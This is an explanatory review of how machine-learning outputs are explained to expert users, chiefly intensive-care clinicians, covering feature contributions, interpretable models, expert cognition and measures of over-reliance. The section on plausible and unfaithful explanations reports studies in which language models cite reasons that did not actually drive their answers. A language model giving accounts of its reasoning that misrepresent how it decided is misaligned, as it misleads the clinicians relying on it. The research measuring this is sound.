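# Designing Explanations of Machine-Learning Outputs for Expert Users

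## What the model shows and what an explanation adds

A machine-learning model finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to a new one. The model output is what it returns for the new case, such as a label, a risk score, a ranked list or a text. An explanation is anything shown on the screen beside the output to tell the user why the model gave it. Hospitals and banks show these outputs to expert users, such as doctors or fraud analysts, who are trained in the subject of the task and make the final decision themselves, but usually know little about machine learning. Research on explaining outputs to them draws on computer science for methods of producing explanations, and on the psychology of expert judgement. Most of this research comes from medicine.

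### A patient at 34%

A 71-year-old patient is in an intensive-care unit two days after abdominal surgery. Every few minutes, a model uses vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record to estimate the chance that the patient will deteriorate within eight hours. At 4 a.m. it returns 34%. The baseline, the model's average output for patients in the unit, is 10%.

This patient is fictional, but similar tools exist. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed intensive-care staff about a prototype alert. The prototype, developed on data from a Queensland hospital, gives up to eight hours' warning and lists the three factors that contributed most to the alert.

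The baseline belongs beside the 34% because readers can't tell from the number alone whether it is alarming or routine. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 interfaces for health professionals and counted 15 kinds of information on them. One design in their review gave similar context by placing each patient's score on a histogram of scores for comparable patients.

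More can go beside the number. A confidence statement might read "34%, probably between 26% and 43%". It tells the doctor how far off the estimate could be, though not where it came from. A list of feature contributions does address the "why". A feature is one input to the model, such as the blood lactate value, and its contribution is the share of the prediction credited to it. For this patient the list could look like this:

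| Feature | Value | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood lactate (rises when tissues lack oxygen) | 3.1 mmol/L | +8 |
| Respiratory rate | 26 per minute | +7 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 mmHg | +5 |
| Creatinine (rises when the kidneys fail) | 1.9 mg/dL | +3 |
| Urine output | 25 mL per hour | +2 |
| Age | 71 | +2 |
| Temperature | 36.9 °C | −1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | −2 |

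The contributions sum to 24 percentage points, the difference between 10% and 34%. Developers often compute them as Shapley values, which are calculated using a rule from game theory for dividing a total among those who produced it.

The screen could also show how similar patients fared: "Of the 50 past patients with records most like this patient's, 16 deteriorated within eight hours." Or it could show a written rationale, now usually generated by a language model: "Raised lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest early sepsis."

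Suppose the patient also has a chest X-ray, which a second model labels "pneumonia, 85%". Its inputs are pixels, so a table of them would not be useful. The usual explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that influenced the output. A simpler alternative is an outline around the suspicious area.

Each of these items can affect a doctor differently, so Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat a display as a collection of separate cues instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They watched 25 physicians work through sepsis cases with eight kinds of cue and found that each kind had its own pattern of influence. For example, some helped resolve a contradiction in the record, and others brought an alternative treatment to mind.

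### Local and global, added and built in

The table of contributions is a local explanation because it concerns this patient at this hour. A global explanation describes the model in general. It might rank the features by their importance across all patients, or plot how the predicted risk changes as lactate rises while everything else stays fixed. The two can differ sharply. For example, age could be among the most important features across the unit but add only two points for this patient.

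Explanations also differ in how they come about. Many models are black boxes, with too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. To explain one, developers run a second procedure after the fact, typically feeding the model altered versions of the case and recording how the output moves. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. One such model, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes, is the explainable boosting machine. In its basic form it computes

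score = β₀ + f₁(lactate) + f₂(respiratory rate) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability. Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The whole curve for lactate is a global explanation; its height at 3.1 mmol/L is the exact contribution for this patient, with no second procedure to approximate it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes work should use only readable models, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. On tabular data, readable models can be about as accurate as black boxes, despite the standard objection that they are less accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that an explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 on screening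 for heart disease, while four less readable models scored between 0.843 and 0.844. This result is weak evidence about X-rays, where a separate curve for every pixel would be as opaque as a black box.

Doctors do not always like a model that statisticians can read. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians in Pavia a readable model and a black box for the same task, deciding whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed. The readable model was a Bayesian network, which links the features in a web of probabilities. The black box came with two after-the-fact explanations, a list of contributions and a small decision tree. The clinicians preferred the list of contributions because it was simple. They also agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were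 wrong. This is an early sign of over-reliance, which means following the model where one's own judgement would have been better.

### Plausible and unfaithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping the two separate because an explanation can have either without the other.

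Most intensive-care doctors would find the written rationale, "Raised lactate, fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest early sepsis," reasonable, but it could still be a false account of how the model reached 34%. This would happen if nurses in the hospital that supplied the training data measured lactate at night only when a patient worried them, and the model learned from the timing of the test while nearly ignoring the result. A developer could find this out by replacing the lactate value with a normal one, leaving the other inputs unchanged and running the model again. If the score is still 34%, the lactate value did not affect it. The doctor at the bedside cannot run this check, and would misread the next high score that follows a routine night-time sample.

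Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a test of this sort on six language models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts as reasons for its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one question, about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosomal disorder, and listed the facial features among its reasons. Deleting those features did not change its answer, but deleting the heart defect did. Over all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

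That figure probably exaggerates the problem. When either of two clues is enough to produce an answer, deleting one won't change the answer, even if the model used both. Answers that a model strongly favors are also hard to change, which may be why cited concepts affected correct answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%). The models were also mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do, on average, help other models predict what the explaining model will do. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% of those from two very small models.

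The reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but implausible, can be useful. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes an image classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights the printed text instead of the tumour looks absurd, but it accurately shows what the model relies on, and therefore that nobody should use it.

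Expert judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not settle it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An accuracy gain from an explanation therefore shows that the explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg hold readable models to the same standard, treating their readability as a claim to be tested.

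Faithfulness is hard to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. After-the-fact methods can also contradict each other. In the Queensland prototype, two methods explained the same correct alert for one patient. The top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the three factors from the other did. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of case, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

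### Purposes and readers

How faithful an explanation must be depends partly on its purpose. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, drew up a list of objectives from the literature, and four of the jobs it covers apply to the patient at 34%. The doctor wants to check whether one prediction rests on a real change in the patient or on a spoiled blood sample. Over months, the same doctor may learn from the model, perhaps noticing a warning sign underrated in textbooks. An engineer wants to debug the model. An auditor wants to know whether it meets a law or the hospital's own standard. This discussion concerns checking and learning, since experts do both with a model while they work. The other jobs place different demands on an explanation. For example, an engineer hunting for faults can use an implausible heatmap and has time to study it.

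Developers and experts also start from different knowledge. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, followed a year of joint design work in a neurological intensive-care unit in Zurich. The tool predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. Its developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so they added a panel showing how each laboratory value raised or lowered the predicted risk over time. An attending physician dismissed it: "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know what the team had done on the day of an earlier peak in the risk, whether there had been a scan, and whether the patient had developed the condition.

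The clinicians checked the output against the patient, while the developers checked it against the data. When the panel attributed part of the risk to a high white-cell count, a resident who knew of no such link suspected a chance correlation. Another physician recognized that an unfamiliar marker might instead be a discovery. Both reactions require medical knowledge, which is why it is worth explaining outputs to experts. Only four of the study's 112 participants were developers, so it offers limited evidence about how developers think.

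A layperson has the opposite difficulty. The patient's daughter, told that creatinine added three points, cannot judge whether three is too many. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that people planning fertility treatment asked about things the model did not include, above all their own medical conditions, and concluded that the usual methods of explanation do not carry over to patients. Suresh and colleagues caution against ranking everyone on one scale from novice to expert. A doctor may know a great deal about medicine and almost nothing about machine learning, and the daughter may know something about the patient that is not in any record.

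### What clinicians asked for in 2019 and since

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early attempt to ask clinicians directly. It reports interviews with ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care group had to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about.

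The clinicians most wanted to see the features driving the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own reading of the patient, particularly where the two disagreed. They also wanted a certainty score, and some suggested that the system issue alerts only when certainty was very high, since they already had too many alarms. Those in intensive care wanted to see what had changed in the patient to produce the alert. Similar past patients appealed to clinicians much less when time was short. They saw some value in such cases for diagnosis, but it was unclear what "similar" should mean, since two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Many thought of an explanation as a way to help justify a decision to colleagues and families.

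The interviews covered only ten people from one hospital, most of them already familiar with clinical machine learning. None of them used a working tool, so the interviews record only what clinicians expected to help. A smaller study from the same year suggests why a list of the features driving a prediction might still fall short. *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis* (Xie, Chen and Gao, 2019) reports interviews with six doctors. They ranked findings partly by how bad it would be to ignore them and how soon the doctors had to act, whereas a table of contributions ranks findings by their effect on the model's output.

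Later interviews have shifted the emphasis. The 14 doctors and nurses who saw the Queensland prototype in 2024 mostly did not mind when two methods gave different reasons for an alert, as long as the alert was right. They expected explanations to matter most for junior staff and unfamiliar cases, and to matter less once staff knew from experience whether they could trust the tool. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked for facts about the model as a whole: which patients it had learned from, how well it performed in clinically meaningful terms, and when not to use it. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews about software that reads heart tracings. Most of the clinicians did not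 particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer if its accuracy was high, and one wanted to know less in everyday practice.

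## How experts recognise patterns and read a model's output

A doctor who opens the record of the patient scored at 34% has usually started guessing the cause before reaching the table of contributions. Psychologists first studied this kind of rapid recognition in chess players, whose ratings measure skill far more precisely than a job title does.

### Chunks on a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found no gross difference in how chess masters and weaker players thought. Masters considered about as many moves and searched about as far ahead, but the moves they considered were better. The groups did differ on a memory test, in which de Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and accuracy dropped sharply below master level.

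In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces placed at random. After seeing a real middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds, the master replaced about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master had no advantage on the random boards, so the master's general memory was evidently ordinary. All three players did worse on those boards than the beginner had done on real positions.

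Chase and Simon attributed the difference to chunks, groups of pieces that a player perceives and remembers as one unit. If short-term memory has room for only about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be holding them in groups of four or five. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, the researchers filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Players usually placed pieces from a single glance within two seconds of each other, but took longer between pieces when they looked at the position again. On their account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory.

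Three players make a very small sample, but the main idea has held up. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later re-run with different apparatus, confirmed the two-second boundary and found that masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master had. The result for random boards needed correcting. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in all but the 1973 experiment. The advantage is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher recall about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a real one.

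Chunking theory predicts this remaining advantage, because a player who has stored tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance. Theories that attribute expertise to a deeper understanding of the whole position do not predict it, because, as the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out, random material has no high-level structure to understand.

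Chess masters lose nearly all of their advantage when the pieces stand in arrangements they have not learned, and this matters more for display design than the small advantage that remains. A list of laboratory values sorted by their effect on a model's output likewise puts familiar information in an unfamiliar order. The analogy is loose, since a re-sorted list still contains every value and a doctor has more than five seconds to read it, but it suggests that a list could slow an expert down without leaving anything out.

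### Scripts, remembered patients and facets

The link between expertise and recall is less simple in medicine than in chess, where masters remember more. *Expert/Novice differences in Diagnostic Medical Cognition* (Cuthbert, duBoulay and colleagues, 1999) reviewed experiments in which doctors and students read a written case and then recalled it. In one, clinicians took in the case faster and in larger chunks than novices, yet recalled fewer chunks. Experts and novices differ more clearly in how they organise a case than in how much they recall.

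The review describes a scheme with four levels. An observation is anything that might be relevant, and a finding is an observation that may matter clinically, such as the patient's lactate of 3.1. A facet is a cluster of findings that suggests a general kind of problem without naming a disease. For the patient at 34%, raised lactate, low blood pressure and scant urine could form the facet "poor circulation". A diagnosis, such as sepsis or internal bleeding, explains everything at the lower levels. Cardiologists solving heart cases formed hypotheses as broad facets, which split the problem into manageable parts. Endocrinologists given the same kind of case mostly used narrower hypotheses that explained one or two findings.

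Experts also form their hypotheses early. Endocrinologists working through a hormonal case quickly produced several hypotheses and fitted later information into them without adding new ones. Cardiologists given hormonal cases kept generating hypotheses and had trouble ruling out the old ones. Forming hypotheses early helps only if the hypotheses are good. In another experiment, physicians began with fewer and more general hypotheses than students, which may protect them from settling too soon on a specific disease.

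Researchers disagree about whether doctors compare a patient with an illness script or with memories of particular patients. An illness script is a general account of a disease that covers who tends to get it, how it develops and what it looks like. As *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (Devantier, Minda and colleagues, 2009) describes the dispute, some researchers hold that novices rely on scripts until they have seen enough patients to remember individual cases. Others hold nearly the reverse, that novices rely on memories of a recent or striking patient, while experts use scripts from which the irrelevant details have dropped out.

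Devantier and colleagues tested which similarities between patients experts notice. They asked 11 endocrinologists, eight residents (doctors in specialist training) and 15 medical students to decide which of two patients best matched a third. One option shared surface features with the third patient, such as age and sex. The other shared something that mattered for diagnosis or treatment. For example, a diabetic patient with severe arthritis and one who is blind look different on paper, but both would struggle to inject their own insulin. Endocrinologists chose the clinically relevant match more often than students did, and residents did not differ measurably from endocrinologists. The sample was small and self-selected, as the researchers wrote to 159 endocrinologists and 11 took part. Still, the task illustrates how a doctor may weigh facts that a model's inputs often leave out, such as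 whether anyone at home can help.

### A first impression of an X-ray

Recognition is fastest with images. Kundel and Nodine (1975), in *Interpreting Chest Radiographs Without Visual Search*, showed ten radiologists chest films for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists identified 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. The 70% figure does not measure how often they would call a normal film abnormal. Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013), in *The Gist of the Abnormal*, found that radiologists who saw mammograms for a quarter of a second could tell abnormal from normal better than chance, but could not say where the abnormality was. A first impression therefore gives radiologists some information, but they still need to search the image.

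Radiologists are more orderly when they justify a reading afterwards. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, recorded seven radiologists and six residents explaining 12 chest X-rays to colleagues. Speakers typically pointed to a region, then named what was there in professional terms, such as "ground glass opacity" (a hazy patch). From that finding they moved to an impression, such as infection, and often to a next step, such as a CT scan. They hedged and mentioned alternatives throughout.

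A heatmap with a label covers only the two ends of this sequence, a region and a conclusion. The radiologist has to work out which visible feature in the region supports the label. There may be no feature they can name, because a model can respond to statistical patterns in the pixels that radiologists have no term for. Kaufman and Kirsh propose explanations that follow the radiologists' sequence, but they did not test whether such explanations improve readings.

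### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with adequate feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, and that someone can be expert in one part of a job but not in another.

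Doctors in intensive care face both situations. A doctor who thinks a patient is about to deteriorate will often find out within the same shift whether that was right. A doctor who chooses fluids over a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure sees what happens after the fluids, but never what the drug would have done. Feedback can also be missing altogether. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a scan may not hear that it turned out to be cancer, and a fraud analyst who clears a payment may not learn whether it was fraudulent.

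Where feedback is quick and plentiful, an expert's disagreement with a model is therefore good evidence that the model has missed something. The disagreement may reflect only habit if feedback is poor, however confident the expert feels.

### Testing a hypothesis against the output

An expert who already has a hypothesis about what is wrong with a patient reads an explanation mainly to check whether the model's output fits that hypothesis and, if it doesn't, whether the model or the expert has missed something. To make this comparison, the expert needs an explanation in the same terms as the hypothesis.

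The table for the patient at 34% has no row for poor circulation. A doctor who suspects it has to pick out lactate (+8), blood pressure (+5) and urine output (+2) and add them up to get 15 of the 24 points. To assess breathing, the doctor has to combine +7 for respiratory rate with −2 for oxygen saturation. The doctor also has to use judgement, because low urine output could count towards the circulation or the kidneys. A display that groups the data could do some of this work in advance, though whether that makes experts more accurate is a separate question.

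Clinicians notice the mismatch. One nurse whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed about the Queensland alert wanted it to announce a possible sepsis trigger instead of reacting to a temperature or a heart rate. Another dismissed length of stay as a reason for an alert, because everyone on the unit already knows that long stays carry more risk. The first nurse objected to the units in which the reasons were given and the second to their usefulness, but neither objection concerned whether the model had really used those features.

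### Taking part of the advice

Doctors treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, make many decisions and get poor feedback on them. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used a model that recommends sepsis treatments. The model, called the AI Clinician, learns from past patients which treatments were followed by survival. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends the one of 25 treatments with the best estimated outcome in that state. Each treatment combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers trained their version on data from 18,143 patients.

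Each clinician worked through four real cases on a video call while thinking aloud. The first case came without advice, and the second came with a one-sentence recommendation. The third also had a chart of the five features that most influenced which state the model assigned to the patient. The fourth had a chart of five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with past clinicians' most common choice. Nobody could mark the answers right or wrong, because the best treatment for these patients is unknown.

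The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the feature chart than when it stood alone, and said it increased their confidence more. But the chart hardly changed their decisions. They made the same choice as the model on both fluids and vasopressors about 42% of the time, whichever form the advice took, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

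The clinicians used the advice in four ways, which these averages don't show. Seven ignored it and relied on their own first assessment, although the advice sometimes left them less sure. Two accepted at least part of it in every case. Three either followed it completely or overrode it, depending on how certain they felt. The largest group, 12 clinicians, took some parts of a recommendation and left or postponed others, which the researchers call negotiating.

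In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, the negotiators agreed with the model about fluids or about vasopressors, but not both. Some changed the timing. One accepted that a small vasopressor dose was reasonable but would have given fluids first and added the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids had not worked. Others looked mainly at the dose. One physician who agreed with the general plan was glad to let the model set the amount of fluid because it left one fewer decision to make. Another said that a recommended 75 mL over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

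The feature chart gave negotiators little help in choosing between the parts. One physician had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), but found blood urea on the chart instead. The physician described spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendation came from. Another could not see why low urea would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Neither could have found the reason on the chart, because it explained only why the patient belonged to a particular state, not why one treatment scored best for that state. The study is therefore a weak test of how much an explanation of the treatment choice could help.

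The clinicians also found cases harder when the screen showed more information. Their difficulty ratings were about one point higher with the treatment chart than with no advice. The researchers suggest that the extra evidence made people consider more possibilities. Since every clinician saw the displays in the same order, tiredness could also have contributed.

Eleven of the 24 wanted to gather more evidence at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. One said they would do this to settle a disagreement with the model over the amount of fluid. Gathering more evidence is a sensible response to an output that conflicts with a hypothesis, but a study that counts only acceptances and rejections would not record it.

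Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiation as the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because the negotiators considered several plausible treatments and overrode the model for specific reasons. But a clinician who takes the recommended fluids and leaves out the vasopressor has in effect chosen another of the 25 treatments, one that the model scored lower or had too few past cases to score. That may be wise when the doctor has information the model lacks, but the study has no patient outcomes, so it cannot show whether it was. Seniority did not explain which pattern a clinician followed. Both of the clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were attending physicians, the most senior rank in the study.

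### Senior and junior clinicians

A later study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), did report a difference by seniority. It tested a tool called AICare with 13 participants from nephrology (kidney medicine) and three obstetricians at hospitals in China. The nephrology group judged the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. Each participant assessed five cases from the patient's record alone and five with the tool, which plots the patient's risk over successive visits, lists the most influential features and adds a summary from a language model.

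With the tool, participants reported significantly less mental workload (42 on a 100-point scale, down from 47) and significantly more confidence (3.7 on a five-point scale, up from 3.3). Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this change was not significant (p = .619), so there is no firm evidence that the added confidence was justified. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight nephrology participants, who made 29 correct judgements out of 40 with the tool and 25 without it.

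Screen recordings from 12 participants suggested two styles of use. The nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve about twice per case, and the three juniors less than once. Seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current state. Seniors took slightly longer with the tool than without it, while the juniors' average time fell from 111 seconds to 75 with the tool. The researchers conclude that seniors were testing the model's reasoning and juniors were using the display to structure their own.

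| Group (accuracy comparison) | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Five seniors | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Three juniors | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

These numbers are consistent with seniors checking the display and improving while juniors trust it and get worse, but they are far too small to establish this, and neither change was significant. The label "junior" is also doubtful. The study applies it to people with up to five years' experience, but the participant list suggests that the three juniors in both comparisons were one resident and two nurses who had each worked for more than a decade. If so, any difference could reflect profession as much as experience. Hovering over a curve also doesn't always mean that someone is scrutinising it. Several participants called the chart messy or overwhelming, so some of the seniors may just have been trying to read it.

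In the interviews, physicians compared the tool's output with their own knowledge and the patient's record. One attending physician usually watched albumin and potassium in dialysis patients. When the tool emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone instead, she said it had "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the literature. A chief physician distrusted the tool after it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, because conventional knowledge gave no reason to do so. Another noticed that the written summary cited digestive disease as a risk when the record showed that the patient had none. Checking the record was enough to find that error, but could not establish whether the tool was right to emphasise sodium.

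### What clinicians say and what they look at

Experts tend to trust explanations that agree with them. Twelve of the 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said they came to trust a tool when it matched their own understanding of the patient. A neonatal specialist, comparing two explanations of the same alert, preferred the one that "fits with my ground truth". Clinicians who do this are judging an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model. This can hide errors, because a doctor with the wrong hypothesis will find a wrong explanation convincing if it matches that hypothesis.

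A senior nurse said a poor explanation was tolerable because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. But every alert in the interview scenarios was correct, so the interviews cannot show how clinicians would treat a plausible explanation that came with a false alarm.

Eye tracking can be used to compare such statements with behaviour, but it is laborious outside a laboratory. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated unit wore camera glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. Samples can also be tiny. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays in a pilot study of computer-drawn boxes.

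*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* offers the most direct comparison. It describes a simulation with four kinds of explanation on the screen at once. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, although the one that showed training examples scored only 1.4. The ratings did not correlate with how often physicians looked at the explanation for any of the four kinds. Physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not clearly look more at any of the explanations when the advice was unsafe, which is discouraging if explanations are meant to help physicians catch bad advice.

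Gaze is also an imperfect measure, because a doctor may grasp a simple, useful chart at a glance or stare at a confusing one for a long time. Where the doctor looks next can be more informative than how long they look. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* applies this idea to chest X-rays, treating shifts of gaze between the AI's output and the image as a sign of checking. Its explanations are evidence cards, designed to direct radiologists back to the original image instead of giving them a second opinion. The radiologist can then look at the place in question and decide whether anything is there.

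## Measuring whether experts rely on the model too much or too little

A doctor can say they trust a model and still override it, so researchers measure trust and reliance separately. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as a person's attitude that the model will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is how far the model influences what the person does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by comparing a person's answers before and after they see the model's output.

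Trust and over-reliance can rise together. In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) watched seven primary-care doctors and a nurse diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders, using a prototype that suggested diagnoses. Fuller explanations raised trust but also led participants to accept wrong suggestions, while less complete ones led participants to doubt the system and rely too much on their own judgment. With eight participants in two groups, the study can only suggest a pattern, but it shows why higher trust is a poor goal for an explanation.

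### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a sonographer looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a fetus is 200 days old. The model estimates 220 days, and the sonographer then settles on 214. The weight of advice is 14/20, or 0.7, because the sonographer moved 14 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. A value above 1 means they overshot it, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

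The ratio is unreliable when the person's first estimate is very close to the model's, because the denominator is then close to zero. Nicolson and colleagues drop such cases, so their figures cover only cases in which the person and the model disagreed. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can instead count how often people who initially disagree with the model switch to its answer.

A weight of 0.7 is neither good nor bad until someone knows the true age. Nicolson and colleagues therefore classify each case by who was the better judge of it:

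| | Model closer to the truth | Expert's first estimate closer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert moves towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Expert does not | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the fetus is really 216 days old, the model was off by four days and the sonographer by 16, so moving towards the model was appropriate. If it is 203 days old, the same move was over-reliance. When the true age lies between the two estimates, the definition can count a move as over-reliance even though it improved the estimate. At a true age of 209 days, the sonographer's first estimate was off by nine days and the model's by 11, so the move counts as over-reliance, yet the final estimate of 214 is off by only five. This can happen because the definition depends on whether the sonographer or the model was closer, not on how accurate the final estimate is, and the average of two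 imperfect estimates is often more accurate than either.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the model turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the model was the better choice at the time. If a junior doctor follows a model with a much better record than their own and the model is wrong, the doctor has over-relied by the outcome standard but not by the strategy standard. Most experiments use the outcome standard because it is easier to score.

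### An invented example with 100 cases

In this invented example, an expert answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 cases, first alone and then with advice from a model that is right in 80 of them.

| | Expert right alone | Expert right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 58 | 74 |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 7 |
| All 100 cases | 70 | 81 |

With advice, the expert gets 11 more cases right and does slightly better than the model alone. This is a net gain, because the expert gets five cases wrong that they would have gotten right without the model. The expert also under-relies on the model in six cases, getting them wrong even though the model had the correct answer.

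Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the model is right. Advice adds 16 correct answers in 80 cases when the model is right, a gain of 0.20 per case, and removes five in 20 when it is wrong, a loss of 0.25 per case. If those rates stay fixed and the model's accuracy is a, the net change per case is

0.20a − 0.25(1 − a)

which is zero when a = 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. Below that accuracy, the expert does better alone. Models can get worse when they move to a new hospital, and the staff may not notice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the example of a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone independent evaluated it. It turned out to miss two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

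Fixed rates are a strong assumption, since an expert who noticed the model getting worse would presumably follow it less.

The example also shows why agreement with wrong advice overstates the harm. With advice, the expert gives the same wrong answer as the model in 13 of the 20 cases, but would have done so in eight of them without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software produced a wrong suggestion but never showed it, doctors still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = .09), so the apparent over-reliance in the first figure may largely come from cases that mislead doctors and software alike.

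### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first number or opinion encountered. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not depend on what people believe about machines. A doctor who would have put the intensive-care patient's risk at 15% might say 30% after seeing the model's 34%, even while thinking the model unreliable.

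Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

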